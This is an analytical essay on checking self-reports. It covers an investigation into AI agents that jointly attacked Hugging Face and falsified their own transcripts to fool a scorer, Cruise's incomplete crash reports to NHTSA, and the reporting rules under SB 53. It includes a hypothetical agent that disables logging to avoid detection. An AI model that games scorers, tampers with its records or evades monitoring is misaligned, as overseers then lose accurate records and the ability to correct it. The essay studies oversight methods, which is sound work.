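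Repeating some sweeps with another company's model would have been a partial test. If GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to protect other copies of itself, the other model might not have told the same lie, but both models could still have made the same honest mistakes.

This problem matters most for findings that something did not happen. The sweeps found only rare and weak signs that the attacking agents wanted to hide from people, and no case of an agent trying to alert a human. The finding about hiding may be right, but a model that interprets deceptive behaviour too charitably would also produce it. The team's first sweep for deception missed that agents were altering their own transcripts.

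The finding about the agents' motive has better support. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. An analysis agent later classified 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. It concluded that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts.

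The researchers did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives are often hard to tell apart. But messages on the board show that the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours. The agents believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so information about the scorer was more useful to them than stolen answers.

### Estimating what was missing

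The message board gave the researchers a second record to check the transcripts against, which they needed because reading a set of transcripts doesn't reveal what is missing from it. If an agent posted a message, its transcript should contain the action that posted it. The researchers could therefore pick random messages from the board and search the transcripts for the matching actions. The share of messages with a match estimates how much of the board's activity the transcripts cover.

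This mattered because OpenAI had selected the transcripts. It first supplied about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the board. At the researchers' request, it then supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. OpenAI had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could miss agents that helped in other ways.

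On the second visit, the team drew 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. An analysis agent found an author for only three of the 15. The 95% confidence interval for the share of attack messages whose authors it could find was 4% to 48%, so even this small sample suggested that most of the activity was missing.

OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15 messages to their authors, so the first search had missed half of the authors it could have found. Such misses make the set look less complete than it is, which is safer than making it look more complete. OpenAI also repeated the test with about 300 messages related to the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to about 20–30%.

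For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple text search for the board's address. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. An analysis agent again tried to find who wrote 100 random messages, this time on any subject.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
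| Found a likely author, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a system reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found a likely author, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that likely wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, and Wijk and colleagues write in their text that the agent found six authors without the exact action, not seven. This slip matters little because the set included at least 99 authors under either count.

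The researchers conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. They matched 99 of the 100 sampled messages to these agents, which supports "at least 95%" at 95% confidence, but not much more. Five of the matches are only likely, and without them the lower limit falls to about 90%. The researchers also estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, because many transcripts are incomplete. The 93 exact matches are consistent with this estimate, but the true share could be as low as 87%.

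The test covers messages rather than agents, so it can miss agents that posted little. If 100 agents had each posted one message and were all missing from the set, their messages would make up only about 0.16% of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files. A sample of 100 would have an 85% chance of including none of them.

The investigation also provides little information about activity outside the main message board. The agents had other ways to communicate, including at least one other board. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the software repository, but the researchers did not examine this estimate carefully. An agent that never used the main board would normally be missing from both the message sample and the text search results.

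An analysis agent did the tracing, so the test still relied partly on the unreliable checker. But a reported match is much easier to verify than a summary of an agent's motives. Once the analysis agent has done the long search through 1,300 transcripts and found the action, a person only needs to open the transcript at that place and compare the text.

### Reconstructing the times

The researchers also needed to know the order of events, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer. They then estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming that each step took equally long. If an agent saw 12:00 and 12:10 with nine steps in between, they would estimate that the fifth step happened at 12:05.

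They tested this method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

Known times tend to be close together, so these tests do not show how well the method works in long stretches without a known time. Estimates are less reliable in those stretches, and more tests of the same kind would not show how much less reliable they are.

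OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions for comparison. Ten were moments when the agent had seen the time, and their reconstructed times were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and their estimated times were correct to within a few minutes. Only the second ten test the estimates, and ten successes out of ten are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. The comparison included no actions from before an agent first saw the time or after it last did.

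Errors of a few minutes matter little in an hourly chart of activity, but they may lead to false claims about which agent did something first. One sweep appeared to show an agent altering its transcript before the message board existed. The researchers now think this finding is wrong, possibly because the estimated time was inaccurate.

### When agents alter the raw record

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, the agent falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

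The agents did this because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents' expectation of one made the record less reliable. In their written reasoning, agents that considered altering transcripts always wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but people later had to use the altered record.

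The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96, since the sweep missed several cases that the researchers already knew about. They could estimate the total by running a second, independent sweep. If it found 80 altered transcripts, including 60 of the original 96, then the first sweep caught 75% of the cases found by the second. If the 96 transcripts are about 75% of all altered transcripts, the total is about 128. If both sweeps used the same model, they would probably miss many of the same cases, and the estimate would be too low.

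Even a raw log can therefore contain false entries. If an agent falsifies an entry and a checker accurately summarises it, a spot check against the transcript will find no error. To detect the falsification, the supervisor needs another source that the agent did not control.

The message board was a second source, but agents may have been able to alter it. By 19 July they had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages and fail. They consider major changes unlikely, though they did not have the transcripts from those last days. Hugging Face kept its own logs, which would be harder for agents to falsify in a way that matched their transcripts. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in those logs.

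The agents' chains of thought were also a useful source. Some agents described in their reasoning how a test had replaced the real result, and a sweep found no evidence that agents tried to manipulate their reasoning. The researchers are not sure why, but they suggest the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them.

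More serious falsification could have gone undetected. The researchers think this is unlikely because simple tests are a long way from changes that erase their own traces, and they would expect to have seen some cases in between. This argument is reasonable for agents that developed their methods step by step and shared their progress on the board. But the researchers did not search the board thoroughly for signs of a breakthrough, and agents that succeeded completely would have left little evidence in the transcripts.

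### Scope, redaction and time

Shortly before the investigation, METR listed what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would need. According to The Decoder, the list included complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of the training data. The investigators had nearly complete transcripts for most of the period they studied, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope.

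The investigation also did not cover several other important questions, such as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed period ended on 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigation is therefore much better evidence about what happened on the message board that week than about how these models tend to behave.

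OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, and some of the others appear only as paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, just as the researchers had to trust their analysis agents.

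The researchers acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Evaluators given longer access to a company may face the same pressure. The three researchers accepted no payment beyond the free credits and stand by their conclusions.

The investigators' strongest defence of relying on AI agents is that a similar investigation without them would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The reading times support this, since three people could not have read everything even in several months. But with more time, they could have measured how often the analysis agents were wrong.

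Staff at the UK AI Security Institute recognised a similar need after reviewing 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. Many exceeded 10,000 words, though that is still far shorter than a million tokens. The staff read a sample by hand, then used programs and a language model to analyse more. Measuring the transcripts' length led them to discover that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. They recommended that future reviews use samples that can put a statistical limit on how common a problem is, and check the language model's labels.

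The METR and Redwood researchers took samples of this kind to test how complete their transcripts were, but they give no error rate for the claims in the analysis agents' reports. Checking 300 randomly chosen claims for 20 minutes each would have taken 100 hours, which is less than a working week for three people. If every claim had held up, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. That bound would depend on the checkers being able to recognise an account that was accurate but too charitable.

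## Companies reporting to regulators on their own systems

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read transcripts, although OpenAI chose which ones to supply. A regulator often receives only a report, written by the company that built the system after it reads the raw record. The company is then the local checker, and it may lose money or its operating permit if the report looks bad.

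A 2023 car crash in San Francisco shows what can go wrong when a company reports to regulators on its own system. The case is unusually well documented because a law firm later reviewed the company's internal messages.

### One crash, five videos

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, whose majority owner was General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. These facts appear in the *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

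After the collision, the car moved again to pull over. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), the car's detection system had not registered anyone underneath it. Cruise says the car had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one.

The raw record included the car's camera footage and more than 100 photos and videos taken at the scene, some of which showed a trail of blood. Cruise made five videos of the crash from the car's footage. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the five videos in its report on the company's conduct, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

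| Length | What the video shows | Who outside Cruise saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The other car hitting the pedestrian | Apparently nobody |
| 12 seconds | The same impact, and the pedestrian landing in front of the Cruise car | Apparently nobody |
| 14 seconds | Also the Cruise car hitting her | Police |
| 21 seconds | A slowed-down version that stops just before the Cruise car hits her | Journalists |
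| 45 seconds | The whole crash, including the dragging | NHTSA and several city agencies |

Only the last video shows the dragging, in one of its nine camera views. The journalists' version is longer than the one the police received but shows less of the crash.

### What Cruise told NHTSA

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Notes from a preparatory meeting call the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play NHTSA the 45-second video and explain the movement if anyone asked.

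The video kept freezing during the call. At least two participants recalled that the presenter also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. As the call ended, NHTSA asked for a copy of the video, and Cruise sent it at 1:40 that afternoon.

An hour later, Cruise filed its first written report, which NHTSA at the time required within one day. The form required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report did not mention the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft to three colleagues for approval, including two lawyers who knew the car had moved again. Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the second movement. Some employees later told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form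 covered only the collision itself.

A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked three colleagues whether there was any update on the incident, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal understood him to mean that there was no news about the incident either, and the second report stated that there were no updates.

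Cruise's procedures made this mistake hard to catch. The paralegal needed a colleague's approval if he decided that a report required an update, but not if he decided that it didn't. Cruise's lawyers would have checked his work if he said there was something new to report, but not if he mistakenly said there wasn't, much as Anthropic's reviewers mostly see users whose summaries look harmful.

Cruise first reported the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed it to do so.

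### How the omission came to light

NHTSA found the omission by watching the video it had requested, which was in effect a spot check. The check was easy because the agency already had the video when the report arrived, and watching it took less than a minute. On 13 October an NHTSA official told Cruise employees that the agency had learned of the dragging only from the video. Three days later NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

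California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintains that the video Cruise showed at their meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency. Several of the Cruise employees present recalled showing the 45-second version, though with connection problems. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer did not settle which version they had shown. There would have been little to dispute if the department had received a copy, as NHTSA did. The department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

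In the consent order, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to give NHTSA regular additional reports for at least two years. Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order does not include the number of reports Cruise reviewed, so the four corrections do not give an error rate.

In November 2024 Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and to meet conditions for three years, and prosecutors can revive the case if it breaks them.

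Quinn Emanuel had earlier blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The admission does not prove this finding wrong, since a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. But Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators.

### What NHTSA requires now

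NHTSA first ordered companies to report such crashes in 2021. The current rules, set out in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover fully automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

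- **Within five days of learning of a crash**, companies must report it if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or if an airbag opened. For automated driving systems, they must also report any crash after which a vehicle was towed away.
- **By the 15th of the following month**, they must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems if damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.
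- **By the 15th of the following month**, they must also update a five-day report if they have received important new information.

The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series.

The 2025 version of the order dropped the scheduled ten-day update. This saves paperwork, but companies no longer have a set time when they must review their first report. Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed anything, so on a literal reading it received no new information about it later. The current order does instruct companies to contact NHTSA when they discover an error. The loss may be small, since Cruise failed to use the scheduled update when it had one.

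Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. A missing report can now mean either that there were no crashes or that the company failed to report one. The countdown protocol has the same weakness.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026) announced that the order would stay in its current form for now. The agency rejected requests to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It plans to make the order, which otherwise expires in 2028, a permanent regulation.

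### Why crash counts cannot be compared

The crash reports that NHTSA publishes are not enough to compare companies' crash rates, because the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose company A reports 30 crashes and company B reports 10. If A's cars drove 10 million miles and B's drove one million, A had 3 crashes per million miles and B had 10.

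Total mileage may still not be enough, because some roads are more dangerous than others. Suppose two companies each drive 10 million miles.

| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| City driving | 36 crashes in 9 million miles (4 per million) | 6 crashes in 1 million miles (6 per million) |
| Motorway driving | 1 crash in 1 million miles (1 per million) | 18 crashes in 9 million miles (2 per million) |
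| Total | 37 crashes (3.7 per million) | 24 crashes (2.4 per million) |

D does worse on both kinds of road, and its overall rate is lower only because it drives mostly on motorways. Like an average over phones, the overall rate doesn't show the results for each group that matters.

Companies also differ in the share of their crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. If two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes but one learns of 95 and the other of 40, the one with better monitoring will appear more dangerous. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of another after a month,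 when federal investigators contacted it.

Even one company's counts are hard to compare over time, because the 2025 amendment changed which crashes are reportable. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could come from the new damage threshold alone.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require standardised reports of miles driven. The agency has shown that it can collect such figures, since its settlement with Cruise required the company to report mileage and vehicle numbers for each postal district, and whether a safety driver was on board. NHTSA describes the general order, by contrast, as an early-warning mechanism. A single report can show that a crash needs investigation, but not how common such crashes are.

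Knowing the mileage would still leave the injury rate uncertain. Cruise said this was the first time one of its driverless cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If the risk per mile was constant, a first injury after five million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from about one per 1.4 million miles to one per 200 million.

### California's summaries of AI risk

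In September 2025, California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a reporting law for developers of the most advanced AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

One of those rules covers *internal use*, such as a company having its own model write code or run experiments before releasing it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing.

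The developer reads the logs, assesses the risk and writes the summary. The statute does not specify what a summary must contain, so the developer largely chooses what to leave out. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

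Cruise's second report shows why this exception could be hard to apply. The paralegal who wrote that there were no updates apparently believed it, but many of his colleagues knew what the report left out. Whether such a statement was made in good faith may depend on whether a court considers what its author knew or what the company knew.

### One finding, summarised twice

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. To see what information might remain after both steps, suppose a developer examines 2,000 internal runs of a coding agent. In three of them, the agent switched off a logging program before doing something it was not allowed to do.

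| Document | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Raw record | The transcripts, including two in which the agent wrote that it wanted to avoid detection |
| Developer's assessment | The three cases, how the agent obtained the necessary permissions, and how the developer responded |
| Summary sent to the office | "Rare interference with monitoring, since corrected. Overall risk remains low." |
| Office's annual report | One more incident in a total, or nothing |

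The summary could be accurate, but it omits the agent's stated reason and the number of runs the developer examined. The office cannot tell whether "rare" means three in 2,000 or three in two million.

The finding may then be left out entirely, because the annual report covers *critical safety incidents*, not the summaries of internal-use assessments. A model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident only if it undermined the developer's controls or monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge this, and if it concludes that the risk did not rise materially, it need not file an incident report.

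If a company does file a report, the public may learn only that the office reviewed, say, three incidents of this kind. The incidents could have happened at three different companies or all at the same one, which might then warrant investigation. Readers of the anonymised version can't tell which, because only the office is told who filed each report.

The law exempts the summaries and incident reports from public records requests, so until the first annual report appears, people outside government have little evidence of how well the system works.

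### When the deadline starts

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, as NHTSA's five-day period starts when a company learns of a crash.

A regulator that relies on a company's own reports can learn of a breach months after it happens. In a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI agent acted in June 2026, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. So between 32 and 91 days passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days before the government did.

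A 15-day rule could have shortened only the second period, and only if OpenAI learned of the breach before 26 August. SB 53 probably would not have applied anyway. It does not cover every data breach, and its reports go to California rather than to the government affected.

To shorten the first period, a rule would have to require companies to look for incidents. For cars, Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to clarify that a manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles has a duty to identify and report crashes. At present, companies must pass on new information they receive, but they do not have to look for it. A duty to look would also remove the advantage that companies with poor monitoring now have in the published counts.

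### Ways to check a company's report

NHTSA caught Cruise's omission because it asked for the raw record. Companies may also omit less if they know the regulator sometimes asks for raw records even when nothing looks wrong. But a video of one crash is far easier to check than months of AI transcripts, and a regulator would need tools and staff to search them. SB 53 does not explicitly give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand the transcripts behind a summary, although the Attorney General could seek them in an investigation.

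Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits. An auditor could check a random sample of a company's reports. If 5% of the reports had a serious omission, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the auditor chooses the sample and the company cannot alter the records first.

With such access, Quinn Emanuel reviewed over 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people, and discovered the misunderstanding behind the second report, which nobody could have found by watching the video. But the review began only after California had suspended Cruise's permit, and it took three months. A regular audit might have found the weak approval procedure before the crash.

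Outside evaluators who work inside a company could act sooner. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026 and that OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it. An evaluator with access to Cruise's meetings on the morning after the crash would have known about the dragging before the company filed its report. That would have helped only if the evaluator could also see the report and was free to contact NHTSA. The METR and Redwood investigation showed that the terms of access can limit what outsiders examine and what they publish. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily may also decline to renew the arrangement.

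Regulators can also learn from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew enough to alert NHTSA. But many of them may never have seen the written report, so they could not have known it was incomplete, and the person who wrote it said he did not know about the dragging. A company could make omissions easier to notice by showing each report to the people who worked on the incident before filing it.

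These measures work best together. An employee might tell an auditor which record is missing, and a regulator could then demand it. But two reviewers who both rely on the company's summary would share any error in it.

### Reasons for confidentiality

Companies have several reasons to keep details from the public. A description of how an agent escaped its restrictions could help attackers, and internal assessments may reveal trade secrets. Logs can also contain private information. One contractor who photographed the crash scene was told to bring his phone to Cruise rather than upload the images to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy.

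Companies also worry about their reputations. When NHTSA was about to open its investigation, Cruise's talking points described such investigations as "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry". Companies may report less if they expect every report to cause bad publicity, which is an argument for some confidentiality. That argument is weaker if the law already requires the information and penalises omissions.

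SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, which they could not see from a summary that left it out.

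NHTSA is stricter and lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items on its form: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. It sets this limit because most of the other information is already widely available from police and public crash databases. In the written account, the company must bracket the specific words it wants withheld and justify the request.

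The dragging would have belonged in that written account. Cruise could have described it in full to NHTSA and asked the agency to withhold any trade secrets from the public version.
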